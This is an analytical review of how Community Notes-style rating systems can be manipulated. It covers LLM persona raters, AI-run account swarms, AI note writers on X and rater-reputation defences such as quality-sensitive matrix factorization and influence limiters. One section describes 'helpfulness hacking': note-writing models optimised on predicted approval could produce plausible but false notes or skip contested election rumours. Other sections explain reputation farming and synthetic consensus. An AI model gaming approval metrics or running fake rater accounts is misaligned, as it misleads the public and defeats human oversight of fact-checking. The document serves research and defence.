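Researchers can see much less at Meta. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians*, reports that Meta publishes a page linking to about 40 helpful notes from the previous 24 hours. Mantzarlis collected 6,519 notes from the month before the midterms through the data feed behind that page. These were enough to study which subjects the notes covered. But the data left out notes that never won approval, so researchers could not use it to find good notes that raters had blocked.

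Meta may release more data. In March 2026, its Oversight Board said the company had promised data "on par" with X's, which the board took to include individual ratings and the history of each note's status. Meta declined to tell Mantzarlis about its plans.

Selvam and colleagues describe Meta's algorithm as publicly disclosed, but de la Fuente and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that Meta and TikTok had not published their algorithms. Both could be right if Selvam and colleagues mean only that Meta has named the method it started from.

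De la Fuente and colleagues report that TikTok had not made ratings or note data for Footnotes public either. Selvam and colleagues know of no publicly disclosed bridging algorithm for fact-checking other than X's and Meta's, so outsiders also appear unable to check Google's scoring.

We therefore can't tell from the documented cases whether manipulation is more common on X than elsewhere. If five accounts had voted down the same politician's notes on Facebook, Meta might have caught them, but journalists would have had no public ratings to search.

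## Language models as raters: forged people and simulated panels

Simple software can click a rating button, but a language model can also read a note that nobody has rated yet and guess how a particular kind of person would judge it. A persona rater is a language model told to rate as a person with a given background or viewpoint would. Someone could secretly use persona raters to run accounts that look like people, or a platform could openly use them in place of a human panel. Models can also write notes for people to rate, and X now gets more than half of the notes it displays this way.

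### What a model adds to a fake account

Contributors rate a note by picking one of three ratings and perhaps a few tags, so the fluent prose that makes language models useful to propagandists matters little here. An account can also acquire a viewpoint without a language model. Selvam and colleagues simulated 100 accounts that reached positions on both sides of the line using only numerical estimates of how raters would receive each note.

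A model would mainly save labour. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by an American think tank, assumes that a volunteer spends 1.5 minutes on each rating. At that pace, building a history of 100 ratings for each of 100 accounts would take 250 hours. Someone running many accounts must also remember each one's supposed views, whereas a model can start from the same written description of them every time. A model can also vary timing and wording with almost no extra work, which would have avoided the identical notes that helped expose the five accounts in the 2024 British election.

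These savings don't help with X's entry requirements, so a model makes accounts much cheaper to run but not much cheaper to obtain.

Accounts run by one model may also give suspiciously similar ratings. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), which proposes a voting protocol for AI agents that maintain a shared knowledge base, contrasts human raters with language-model agents, which tend to conform to one another. X makes direct copying harder because contributors can't readily see each other's ratings. But accounts that share a model could still agree because they make the same judgments, and X uses software to detect this kind of correlation between raters.

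No public study appears to have tested persona raters against a bridging algorithm. Truong and colleagues simulated bad raters that followed fixed probabilities without reading the notes. Laprevotte's November 2026 summary of known weaknesses covered partisan flagging, coordinated minorities and feigned agreement across parties, but included no experiment using language models. The evidence is indirect. Simulations show that well-placed fake ratings can change a note's score, and other work shows that software can predict people's ratings fairly well.

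### AI swarms and the accounts X removed

A "malicious AI swarm" is a group of model-run accounts that keep stable identities, respond to other users and adjust their tactics with little human direction. A swarm could threaten a bridging system by placing members in every camp and producing synthetic consensus, but this is still a forecast. The operations that companies exposed in 2026 were cruder, and public reports of them describe posts and replies, not ratings of notes.

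OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators who used ChatGPT to write comments blaming data centres for rising electricity costs. "Likely inauthentic" accounts then posted the comments on X. OpenAI banned the China-linked users behind this campaign and a second one. Neither campaign appeared to have been effective, according to Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026). In July, X removed 42,000 AI chatbot accounts in a crackdown on automated replies, according to The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026).

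In August, X announced a much larger find, a suspected Chinese bot farm of about 200,000 accounts. Only about 200 were posting about American AI and energy policy, according to Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026). X called the accounts inauthentic, which could mean that language models, simpler scripts or people were running them.

If all 200,000 had joined Community Notes as contributors, they would have enlarged the pool to 1.35 million raters and made up about 15% of it. That is within the 5–20% range in which coordinated raters suppressed targeted notes in simulations. But there is no public evidence that any of them rated notes, and most would first have had to meet the entry requirements.

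The number of accounts is also a poor measure of influence. DiResta (2026), in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again*, recalls six Chinese and Iranian networks that targeted the 2022 American midterms. They produced 705,864 tweets, and 84% of those got no likes. A rating campaign might do better with the same effort, because a rating enters the calculation whether or not anyone notices the account that cast it.

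### A jury predicted from past ratings

A simulated panel can be useful when everyone knows it is simulated. In *Supernotes*, De, Baxter and colleagues (2024) used one to choose among AI-written notes before showing any to people. They suspected that many useful notes fail because each is one-sided or leaves out some of the relevant context.

For each post, they gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini different selections of the existing notes and had it write 100 combined versions. They then scored each version in three steps:

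1. They drew a random jury from the real raters in X's public data.
2. A neural network estimated the chance that each juror would rate the note Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful. It used the text of the post, the text of the note and two numbers about the juror, their viewpoint factor and their leniency.
3. They drew one rating per juror from those probabilities and ran the results through the Community Notes calculation to get a note intercept.

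Drawing each juror's rating at random, according to the probability of each rating, works better than always taking the most likely one. If each of 100 jurors has a 60% chance of choosing Helpful, taking the most likely rating produces 100 Helpful ratings, while drawing at random produces about 60. The top-scoring note also had to use neutral language, avoid speculation, add no new links and fit within 280 characters.

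De and colleagues trained the network on ratings from a set of 2.1 million and tested it on later ones. It scored 0.85 on a measure where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The jury's favourite among the notes on a post had the highest real score 70% of the time, compared with about 36% for a random pick. In an experiment on 100 posts, people preferred the Supernote to the best existing note 75.2% of the time. They also rated Supernotes more helpful than ordinary AI summaries of the same notes in 61.5% of comparisons, so the jury added something beyond good writing.

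These jurors are rough statistical models of real contributors. They aren't persona raters in the strict sense, since no language model was told to play a conservative or a liberal. Two people with the same viewpoint factor and leniency get identical probabilities, even if one is a retired doctor and the other a teenager. The jury was also trained on past ratings, so its predictions reflect any partisan or dishonest habits in them.

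The results are also relevant to secret raters. The network's accuracy suggests that someone could guess fairly well from a new note's text how each camp will receive it, even though X waits 48 hours to release ratings.

### Correcting a persona panel with human ratings

A panel of persona raters can be wrong in a consistent direction, and adding more of them only makes the wrong answer look more precise. Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, using the case of a developer who wants to know how a certain population would rate a chatbot's answers. They compared estimates with known true averages in three test datasets. Averaging the persona ratings gave unreliable confidence intervals, and so did averaging human ratings from a sample that didn't match the target population.

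Their method uses both sources. It first trains a model to predict human ratings, with the persona's rating as one of the inputs. It then calculates

estimate = average predicted rating in the target population + weighted average of (human rating − predicted rating)

The second term measures how far off the predictions are for the people who did rate. The weights make those people resemble the target population and account for people who choose not to answer.

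Suppose a persona panel's predicted ratings for a set of notes average 0.70, and the target population is half left-leaning and half right-leaning. The human sample has 80 left-leaning raters, whose ratings average 0.05 below the predictions, and 20 right-leaning raters, whose ratings average 0.25 below. Without weights, the correction is −0.09 and the estimate is 0.61. Weighting the two sides equally makes the correction −0.15 and the estimate 0.55. The unweighted correction is too small because the panel's predictions were less accurate for right-leaning raters, who made up only a fifth of the sample.

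Guerdan and colleagues call the method doubly robust because it works if either its predictions or its weights are accurate. Accurate predictions leave little to correct, even with poor weights, while accurate weights allow the correction to remove the bias in poor predictions. Both versions assume that people with the same recorded characteristics would rate the same content alike in the sample and in the target population.

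Their tests are better evidence about the correction than about how well language models imitate people, because the researchers deliberately varied the quality of the personas and used wholly or partly synthetic datasets. *Deliberative Curation* doesn't settle that question either, because the 202,315 ratings it replayed, on 1,670 Community Notes, came from humans. Majority voting matched X's verdicts on 99.1% of those notes, and the proposed protocol matched 98.9%. Agreement was this high partly because the sample included only notes that had already reached a verdict, which excluded the contested and little-rated notes that make up most of the total.

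The correction has another weakness for Community Notes, because it treats human ratings as the standard. If coordinated raters supply many of those ratings, the correction will pull an unbiased prediction toward the result they want. It also works on averages over many ratings, so a platform with no human ratings of a new note, or of similar ones, can't tell whether its personas have misread that note.

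### A thousand personas, three opinions

Polling 1,000 people is informative because their individual mistakes tend to cancel out. But 1,000 personas from one model share its training, its gaps in knowledge and its way of interpreting text. If the model misreads a joke as a factual claim, most of its personas probably will too, whatever politics they are assigned.

Suppose each persona's error has the same variance, and *r* is the correlation between the errors of any two. The variance of the average error of *n* personas is then (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n* times the variance of a single one. For independent raters it would be 1/*n*. Equating the two gives the number of independent raters who would be as informative as the panel:

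effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Personas | r = 0 | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 100 | 50.3 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 91.0 | 9.9 | 3.3 |

With a correlation *r* of 0.3, an illustrative value, not a measured one, 1,000 personas count as about 3.3 independent raters. Adding personas cannot raise this number above 1/*r*, so going from 100 to 1,000 gains almost nothing here. Even with a correlation of 0.01, 1,000 personas count as only about 91 independent raters.

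Bridging depends especially on independence between the two sides. Suppose personas on the left and right each have a 10% chance of wrongly approving a certain kind of bad note. If their errors are independent, both approve it 1% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both approve it 3.7% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.9). Bad notes would win approval from both sides almost four times as often, and each such approval would look like real agreement across a divide.

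Human contributors make correlated errors too, since they read the same news and believe some of the same myths. But a developer's update to a model can change the ratings of all its personas at once, which doesn't happen with people. Using models from several developers would probably reduce the correlation, though models trained on much the same text won't be fully independent.

X's scoring model doesn't adjust for any of this. It would treat 1,000 ratings from one model as 1,000 separate observations unless another check discarded them. A platform that openly used a persona panel could adjust for the correlation after measuring it against human ratings, but it couldn't do this for personas it didn't know about.

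### Notes that models write and people rate

X has let approved outsiders run AI note writers since September 2025. It labels their notes as AI-generated, and human contributors rate the notes under the usual rules. The AI writers choose from feeds of posts that X users have flagged, for example by requesting a note or asking X's chatbot, Grok, whether a claim is true.

In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) tested their own AI note writer between November 2025 and January 2026. Grok searched for evidence, and GPT-5-mini decided whether a note was justified and, if so, wrote it. The AI writer published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Li and Bakker compared these with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters.

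R Street covered the whole platform from September 2025 to March 2026, when 24 active AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes. The two studies seem to disagree:

| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Li and Bakker: share displayed | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Li and Bakker: share rated Not Helpful | 1.1% | 4.1% |
| Li and Bakker: median ratings per note | 22 | 51 |
| R Street: share displayed | 18.0% | 8.9% |
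| R Street: share rated Not Helpful | 2.3% | 4.1% |
| R Street: ratings used per displayed note | 304 | 908 |

Timing explains part of Li and Bakker's result. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came before the AI ones, so they collected more ratings, and X's scorer keeps scores low for notes with few ratings. When Li and Bakker rescored the notes using only people who had rated every note on a post, AI notes scored slightly higher than human notes (0.21 versus 0.18).

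The choice of posts probably explains much of R Street's result. Human notes succeeded 18.0% of the time on the posts in Li and Bakker's sample but only 8.9% across the platform. AI writers work on posts where users have already shown they want a note, while people also write about obscure posts that few raters will see. In about 18% of the human notes in R Street's data, the writer also classified the post as not misleading, an option AI writers don't have.

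R Street tries to get around the shortage of ratings by counting only notes that reached a verdict. Of these, 88.8% of AI notes and 68.5% of human notes succeeded. But withdrawing weak notes before raters reject them raises a writer's success rate, and X's own AI writer was doing this by June 2026.

Li and Bakker's breakdown by viewpoint is more informative about bridging. On a scale from 0 to 1, left-leaning raters and raters near the middle both scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human notes. Right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher.

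Raters were more likely to credit AI notes with good sources, and less likely to call them argumentative or biased. They also marked AI notes as "not needed" more often, in 36.6% of critical ratings compared with 25.7% for human notes. The AI writer sometimes took jokes and opinions literally. R Street found the same fault across the platform. One note correctly traced a meme character's origin but missed the joke. A panel of persona raters would be unreliable if they all misread posts in this way.

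AI's share of displayed notes rose from an average of 11% in December 2025 to about 18% in early January 2026, according to Indicator. In the first three weeks of May, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of displayed notes. X later turned out to run most of the leading accounts, though Indicator had described the people behind such accounts as hobbyists and researchers. DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*, reports that in September six accounts operated by X wrote 55% of displayed notes and more than 90% of the notes that AI writers proposed.

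All six accounts use the Community Writer, which X's engineers describe in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). They say it uses the same interface and has the same quotas as outside writers. DiResta points out that outsiders must pay for Grok and for access to X's posts, while X's engineers don't. In June, the Community Writer drafted about 240,000 notes and submitted about 40,000 of them, of which about 3,600 were displayed. That rate, roughly 9% of submissions, is similar to those of other leading AI writers, so volume explains much of its dominance.

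Miller and colleagues argue that AI notes add to human ones, and that the number of notes displayed each day has risen 86% since AI writers arrived. But the share written by X's own accounts suggests that human notes have declined. For every 100 notes displayed before AI writers arrived, 186 were displayed by September 2026. If X's accounts wrote 55% of those, or about 102, people wrote at most 84. The two figures cover slightly different weeks, and human notes might have declined even without AI writers.

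### Writing for approval

Li, De and colleagues (2025) warned of "helpfulness hacking" in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, before X allowed AI note writers. A model rewarded for helpfulness scores may learn to write notes that sound neutral and well sourced but are wrong. The group, which included members of X's Community Notes team, still favoured training on raters' feedback. They proposed using a model to predict how different kinds of users would rate a draft, combining the predictions into an expected note intercept, and using that as the reward.

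The proposal uses a simulated jury like the one in Supernotes to train the writer, so the jury's errors matter more. If a jury scores 100 drafts and its errors vary as much between drafts as real quality does, then on average half of the winning draft's lead over the rest will be error. A larger jury reduces random errors but not the ones its members share, and a writer trained on thousands of such contests could learn to exploit those shared errors. Li and colleagues also worried that writers would converge on a bland style that offends nobody, and suggested rewarding some experimentation.

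X's rules favour AI writers whose notes win raters' approval, even if the writers aren't specially trained to win it. A writer's hit rate is the share of its notes rated Helpful minus the share rated Not Helpful. An AI writer with a hit rate of 10% may submit 50 notes a day, and one with a hit rate of 20% may submit 500.

One of the Community Writer's two writing models is a version of Grok further trained on what raters found helpful in the past. Another customised model predicts whether raters will approve of a draft and rejects the weaker ones. After a note is submitted, the software checks its ratings every minute, grouped by the raters' side of the viewpoint line, and deletes the note if it seems likely to fail. It can delete a note after three ratings if the prediction's confidence is high enough.

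Automatic deletion saves volunteers' time, but it gives early raters more influence over these notes than X's scoring rules do. A note normally needs about five ratings before raters can reject it, and later honest ratings can still reverse the rejection. Ratings can't reverse a deletion, although the software may submit a different note on the same post. Miller and colleagues tested how well the deletion model predicts a note's eventual status, but that test doesn't show how dishonest early ratings would affect its predictions.

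There is no good evidence yet that tuning has made displayed notes less accurate, partly because few people have checked. Miller and colleagues judge the Community Writer by displayed notes, views and ratings used. The accuracy study they cite found that 97% of a sample of notes on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate, but it came out in 2024, before AI writers. In Li and Bakker's test, critical raters tagged 24.0% of AI notes and 22.6% of human notes as incorrect, a difference that could easily be chance. This is mildly reassuring, but a persuasive false note would also fool the raters who apply the tags.

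Human raters do stop some errors. In October 2025, an AI-written note wrongly dated an MSNBC video of protest crowds in Boston to 2017. Raters never approved the note, according to CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025), but screenshots of the draft spread, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a tweet that was later deleted.

Tuning may affect which posts get notes before it affects whether the notes are true. The Community Writer skips posts where it predicts that no note will succeed. On X's largest feed, this filter removed about a quarter of the posts on which a human note did succeed. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes the problem as an independent operator faces it. Accurate, neutral notes on election rumours may never win approval, so a writer optimised only for its hit rate would do better to skip the rumours.

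AI writers still write notes about politics, though. In R Street's data, 15.8% of AI-written political notes were displayed, compared with 5.7% of human-written ones. The available figures don't show how many political falsehoods the AI writers skipped.

### The case for keeping rating human

Li and colleagues argue that people trust Community Notes because of who judges the notes, not who writes them. They would let models write notes without limit but leave every rating to people. If models also rated notes, in their view, the system could become a new form of top-down fact-checking, which many people already distrust.

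The growth of AI writing strengthens their case. When one company's software writes more than half of displayed notes, human raters are the main check on its mistakes and any consistent slant. A persona panel built on Grok would probably miss many of the errors a Grok-based writer makes. Whoever controlled the panel could also shift thousands of ratings at once, without fake accounts, by changing the model or its instructions.

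The case against relying on human raters is that they are slow, partisan and overworked. Most notes never reach a verdict, and each displayed human-written note in R Street's data took 908 ratings. A simulated panel could help by picking out the drafts most worth a volunteer's time, leaving the decisions to people. De and colleagues used theirs this way, and the Community Writer's filters do something similar. In June, the Community Writer produced 52% of displayed notes while using 22% of contributors' ratings.

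Li and colleagues also suggest giving raters AI assistants, including pairs of models that argue for and against a note. This could help raters notice a misquoted source. But if most raters consulted the same assistant and followed its advice, their errors would become correlated even though every account belonged to a real person. Using different assistants, or asking raters for a provisional rating before showing them the advice, might preserve some independence.

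A rule that only humans may rate is also hard to enforce. X can label notes that arrive through its official interface for AI writers, but a rating from an ordinary account doesn't show whether a person or a model chose it. Even a personhood credential would show only that a real person holds the account, and that person could still let a model do all the rating.

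## Rater reputation: giving more weight to raters who track quality

After adjusting for each rater's leniency and viewpoint, the Community Notes model gives careful and careless raters the same influence over a note's score. Giving reliable raters more influence could get good notes displayed sooner and make bad ratings count for less. But reliability is hard to judge because nobody has a definitive record of which notes are helpful, so a platform has to derive each rater's reputation from the same ratings it wants to weight.

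### Rewarding agreement with the verdict

X already rewards agreement through contributors' rating impact and the helpfulness filter. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, argue that this encourages people to guess the verdict instead of reporting what they think. They model a rating as a mixture:

reported rating = w × own opinion + (1 − w) × expected verdict

Someone who privately scores a note at 0.2, expects a verdict of 0.8 and gives their own score a weight *w* of 0.7 would report 0.38. If enough people do this, the model converges to wrong scores for some notes, however many raters it has.

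After Twitter introduced rating impact in September 2022, the smaller of the two viewpoint camps shrank from 41.6% of raters to 36.2%, and its members moved closer to the middle. Among 1,202 raters active both before and after the change, the correlation between their ratings and how well a note matched their viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53. The smaller camp also shifted its rating away from controversial notes by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters.

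These changes fit the theory but don't prove it. Twitter relaxed its standard for helpful notes at about the same time, began showing notes to all American users in October 2022, and changed owners that month. A weaker link between viewpoint and ratings could also mean people had become fairer. Alimohammadi and colleagues did find that established raters moved further than new ones, which suggests the change wasn't only due to new people joining.

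Rewarding agreement penalises honest dissenters even if raters don't change how they rate. A rater who spots an error that most others miss loses reputation.

### Rewarding predictability

Alimohammadi and colleagues propose residual-stability weighting, which doesn't depend on agreement with the verdict:

1. Fit the standard model and calculate each residual, the difference between a rating and the model's prediction.
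2. Average the squares of each rater's residuals.
3. Refit the model, giving each rater a weight of one divided by that average.

A rater who is consistently harsh or consistently favours one camp can have small residuals, because the model already accounts for leniency and viewpoint. Such a rater can disagree with most verdicts and still have plenty of influence. On ratings from July 2023 to June 2024, the method reduced the mean error in predicting the following week's ratings by 5.7% and the median error by 28%. The larger drop in the median suggests that the method improved predictions of ordinary ratings much more than it reduced the largest errors.

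But a rater can be predictable without considering quality. Suppose note scores typically differ from their average by 0.2, and one rater follows a party line exactly, whatever the note's quality. The model's predictions for this rater would typically be off by 0.2, giving an average squared residual of 0.04. In tests by Goyal and colleagues, the standard model's average squared error on held-out ratings was about 0.08, so the partisan would get about twice the weight of an ordinary rater. Someone who always clicks Helpful could benefit in the same way.

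Goyal and colleagues calculated a similar weight from X's data, adjusting for notes whose ratings are hard to predict. The weight rose sharply with a rater's distance from the middle of the viewpoint line.

Alimohammadi and colleagues prove that, with enough data, their weights give the most precise note scores of any set of rater weights. The proof assumes that people report honestly and that everyone's opinion responds equally to a note's quality, with different amounts of random noise. Under those assumptions, more predictable raters are more informative. A partisan who ignores quality breaks the assumption of equal response, so the choice of method depends on how much raters differ in how strongly they respond to quality.

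### Measuring how far a rater follows quality

Quality-sensitive matrix factorization, the method that Goyal and colleagues published in April 2026, estimates that difference. It adds one number for each rater, ρᵤ (rho), to the standard scoring formula:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + ρᵤ × iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

As before, iₙ is the note intercept. If everyone's ρ is 1, this is the ordinary Community Notes model. A rater with a ρ of 0.5 responds half as strongly to a note's quality, and a rater with a ρ of 0 doesn't respond to it at all.

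To estimate ρ, the method first removes leniency and viewpoint from each rating:

adjusted rating = rating − μ − iᵤ − fᵤ × fₙ

It then checks whether a person's adjusted ratings rise and fall with the scores of the notes they rated. With the study's settings, the calculation is

ρᵤ = (sum of adjusted rating × iₙ + 2.2) / (sum of iₙ² + 2.2)

and any negative result becomes zero. The 2.2 pulls ρ towards 1 for people with short histories. Suppose someone has rated 25 notes with a score of 0.3 and 25 with a score of −0.3. If the adjusted ratings equal the scores, ρ is 1. If they move only half as far, it is 0.66, and if they have no relation to the scores, it is 0.33.

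The note's score then becomes

iₙ = sum of (ρᵤ × adjusted rating) / (sum of ρᵤ² + penalty)

A note might receive eight Helpful and four Not Helpful ratings, all from raters of average leniency, with both groups spread evenly across viewpoints. Each Helpful rating is then adjusted to 0.66 and each Not Helpful rating to −0.34. Under the simplified penalties used earlier, the standard model gives the note a score of 0.28. If the supporters have a ρ of 1 and the objectors a ρ of 0.5, the score rises to 0.43, above the display threshold.

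Note scores and raters' ρ values depend on each other, so the method alternates between them. It fits all the other numbers with ρ held fixed, recalculates ρ, and repeats this for five rounds.

Raters do appear to differ in how strongly they respond to quality. Goyal and colleagues split each rater's history in half at random and estimated this responsiveness separately in each half. The two estimates correlated at 0.41 overall and at 0.89 for people with at least 500 ratings. This counts against residual-stability weighting's assumption that all raters respond equally to quality. Most raters differ only modestly, though. The middle 80% had weights between 0.79 and 1.21, and even the cutoff for the lowest 1% was 0.48.

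### Scoring people against one another

Peer prediction is a way to judge raters without an answer key. It scores a person's report by how well it predicts someone else's. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced the method in 2005.

Suppose half of all notes are good and each person judges a note correctly 80% of the time. Someone who thinks a note is good should expect a random other rater to agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A peer-prediction scheme can treat a Helpful rating as a forecast that the other rater has a 68% chance of choosing Helpful, and a Not Helpful rating as a forecast that the chance is 32%. Each rating's score is 1 minus the squared error of its forecast. If everyone else is honest, an honest rating scores 0.78 on average and a dishonest one scores 0.65.

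But if everyone agrees to choose Helpful every time, they all earn 0.90. This is a general weakness. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) explains that honesty is only one of several stable outcomes, and that outcomes in which the reports contain no information can have rewards at least as high. People who can plan together can pick the outcome with the highest reward. Even without a plan, participants in laboratory experiments don't always tell the truth under these schemes, according to *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016).

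Goyal and colleagues compare their ρ to a peer-prediction score because it rewards ratings that move with what everyone else's ratings imply about a note. The method removes viewpoint first, so raters gain little by agreeing with their own camp. They also gain little from ratings unrelated to the note, such as random or constant ratings, which *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) gives as standard examples of uninformative strategies. But there is no proof that honesty is a rater's best strategy under quality-sensitive matrix factorization. A large enough group that rated by some other standard could shift the note scores towards that standard, and its members would then appear to track quality.

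### Results on 45 million ratings

Goyal and colleagues tested their method on 45 million ratings of 365,431 notes from the six months before the 2024 American presidential election. To see how quickly it could judge a new note, they took notes that eventually received at least 200 ratings and scored them from small samples of those ratings. Their method needed about 15 ratings to match the accuracy the standard model reached with 20 (27% fewer), and about 96 to match its accuracy with 160 (40% fewer). Across all the sample sizes they compared, it needed between 26% and 40% fewer ratings.

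"Accuracy" here means closeness to the score that the same model gave the note later, when the note had more ratings. A model that settled quickly on the wrong score would also do well on this test. The test covered only popular notes, so it provides little evidence about the many notes that hardly anyone rates.

They next corrupted the ratings of between 1,000 and 100,000 active raters. A third of these raters voted purely by viewpoint, a third voted at random and a third always chose Helpful. A randomly chosen honest rater had a higher ρ than a randomly chosen corrupted one about 96% of the time (an area under the curve, or AUC, of about 0.96, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect). But the corrupted raters still had an average ρ of 0.48 to 0.62, so they kept about half of the normal influence. They were also easy to spot because they rated this way on every note.

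Goyal and colleagues ran a harder test with coordinated raters. They formed 100 groups of real raters, each group drawn from one side of the viewpoint line, and added their Not Helpful ratings to highly rated notes from the other side. Each rater had a genuine history of at least 50 ratings, and each group targeted as many notes as it had members.

| Raters in each group | Reduction in squared displacement | Reduction in typical distance moved |
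|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8% | 4% |
| 20 | 29% | 16% |
| 40 | 39% | 22% |
| 80 | 31% | 17% |

The study reports the reduction in squared displacement, which makes the protection look larger. In unsquared terms, the typical distance the attackers moved a note's score fell by only 4% to 22%. That would protect some notes near the threshold, but most of the attack's effect would remain.

The researchers also tested the new method on simulated ratings, where they knew each note's true quality and so didn't have to judge a model by its own later scores. The new method's squared error was 37% lower than the standard model's when half of the raters were bad, and 6% lower when none were. The simulation somewhat favours the new method, because the simulated bad raters had a true ρ of exactly zero.

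The bad raters in that simulation also didn't work together. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (2026) tested a different reputation system for AI agents against colluding raters who gave good agents false bad reviews. The system held up while most raters were honest and failed suddenly as the colluders approached half. Even when random and lazy raters are numerous, they disagree with one another, so agreement among honest raters can still stand out. But colluders agree with one another too, and the ratings alone can't show which group is honest.

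### Capping what a new rater can change

A different approach limits the harm raters can do before they have shown they are useful. *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (2008) summarises one such method, the influence limiter, which Resnick and Sami designed for systems that recommend films or articles.

The limiter considers ratings in the order they arrive. When someone rates an item, the system records how far that rating changed its prediction for a particular user, or for a group of users who get the same recommendations. Once that user rates the item too, the system can see whether the change made the prediction better or worse. The most harm a rater can do on the next item is

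net improvement from past ratings + c/n

Here *n* is the number of fake accounts the operator wants to withstand, and *c* is the total harm the operator will tolerate. With *n* at 100 and *c* at 1, a newcomer can add at most 0.01 to the system's error. A rater who has already reduced the error by 0.30 can add at most 0.31.

Each account can therefore do at most *c*/*n* of net harm, and an attacker with up to *n* accounts can do at most *c* across all items. This holds under mild technical conditions, whatever the share of honest raters. Neither of the methods tested on Community Notes has this kind of guarantee.

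To provide this guarantee, the system ignores some useful ratings from honest newcomers. The information it loses from each of them grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of *n*/*c*, so with *c* at 1, planning for 10,000 fake accounts instead of 100 doubles the limit on the loss. Resnick and Sami also proved that any system with the same guarantee must lose about this much in the worst case, because an informed newcomer and a lucky guesser look alike until they have rated many items. No useful system can therefore withstand an unlimited number of fake accounts.

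The guarantee covers only the immediate effect of each rating. An attacker might also cast a rating to change how the system responds to later ones, and Resnick and Sami left this problem open.

Community Notes would have trouble using the limiter as it stands. In a film recommender, the customer's own later rating settles whether they liked the film, but no one person's rating can settle whether a note is good. X could use the note's final score instead, but coordinated raters can influence that score, so the guarantee would no longer hold.

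### Good behaviour for months, then misuse

Reputation farming means rating well for long enough to gain standing, then using that standing to help or block a few chosen notes. All three methods are somewhat vulnerable to it.

Suppose a contributor rates 200 notes exactly as quality-sensitive matrix factorization would want, half with a score of 0.3 and half with a score of −0.3. They then start rating good notes, with scores of 0.3, Not Helpful. For residual-stability weighting, suppose their earlier average squared residual was a typical 0.08. If their leniency and viewpoint factor stay fixed, and other raters keep the note scores steady, the contributor keeps this much of their original weight:

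| Misused ratings | Quality-sensitive (ρ) | Residual-stability weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.55 |

After ten dishonest ratings, the contributor still has most of their influence under either method. The result of the coordinated attack on X's data is consistent with this. When each attacker added about ten bad ratings to a genuine history, quality-sensitive matrix factorization gave the least protection.

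Residual-stability weighting reacts slightly faster in this example, but an account could build up a high weight under it by mechanically following a party line. To earn a high ρ, the account would have to rate good notes above bad ones, which takes more effort and makes its ratings useful in the meantime.

Gaming these methods may not take much more effort. The simulated accounts of Selvam and colleagues rated each note based on its estimated quality as well as their target viewpoint, so they would probably have a ρ near 1. Under residual-stability weighting, their small residuals might even give them more weight than real people. Neither method has been publicly tested against such accounts, but there is little reason to expect either to stop synthetic consensus.

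Goyal and colleagues acknowledge the risk of farming and suggest giving recent ratings more weight. If only the latest 50 ratings counted, ten dishonest ones would reduce the contributor's ρ to 0.71 instead of 0.91. But an attacker would then need only 50 good ratings to restore a damaged reputation, and the estimates for honest raters would be noisier. Among raters with 20 to 50 ratings, the correlation between the two halves of their histories was only 0.33.

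The influence limiter deals with reputation farming by reducing a rater's reputation whenever they make predictions worse. An attacker who has improved predictions by 5 units can later do 5 units of harm, plus the small starting allowance, and must then improve predictions again before doing more. Over the whole period, the system ends up almost no worse off than if the attacker had never joined.

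That guarantee weights every unit of error equally. An attacker could build up reputation on notes about celebrity gossip and use it on a single note about an election. Resnick and Sami chose to limit net harm rather than harm to each item, because a fixed limit per item would waste more of the information from good raters. That trade-off is sensible for a film site, but an attacker on Community Notes may only want to affect one note.

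X's correlated rater detection makes it riskier to farm with a group of accounts than with one, but that protection doesn't come from reputation.

### Newcomers and honest minorities

Quality-sensitive matrix factorization starts every new rater at a ρ of 1. In the earlier example, a rater whose ratings were unrelated to quality fell to 0.33 after 50 notes, but would still be at 0.83 after five. An attacker could therefore replace accounts whose ρ has fallen with new ones. The standard model also places newcomers near the middle of the viewpoint line until it has more ratings from them, so their approval looks nonpartisan.

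Goyal and colleagues mention that raters could start at zero instead. A newcomer whose ratings followed quality perfectly would then reach about 0.17 after five notes and 0.67 after fifty. Fresh accounts would be much less useful to an attacker, but verdicts on notes would take longer. Under residual-stability weighting, a newcomer whose first few ratings happen to match the predictions closely gets an enormous weight unless the platform sets a limit.

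Whether these methods are fair to minorities depends on what the minority disagrees about. Goyal and colleagues' method doesn't appear to penalize raters for being on the left or the right. They found almost no correlation between ρ and how partisan a rater was (−0.075), and the average ρ was nearly the same on both sides (0.98 and 1.01).

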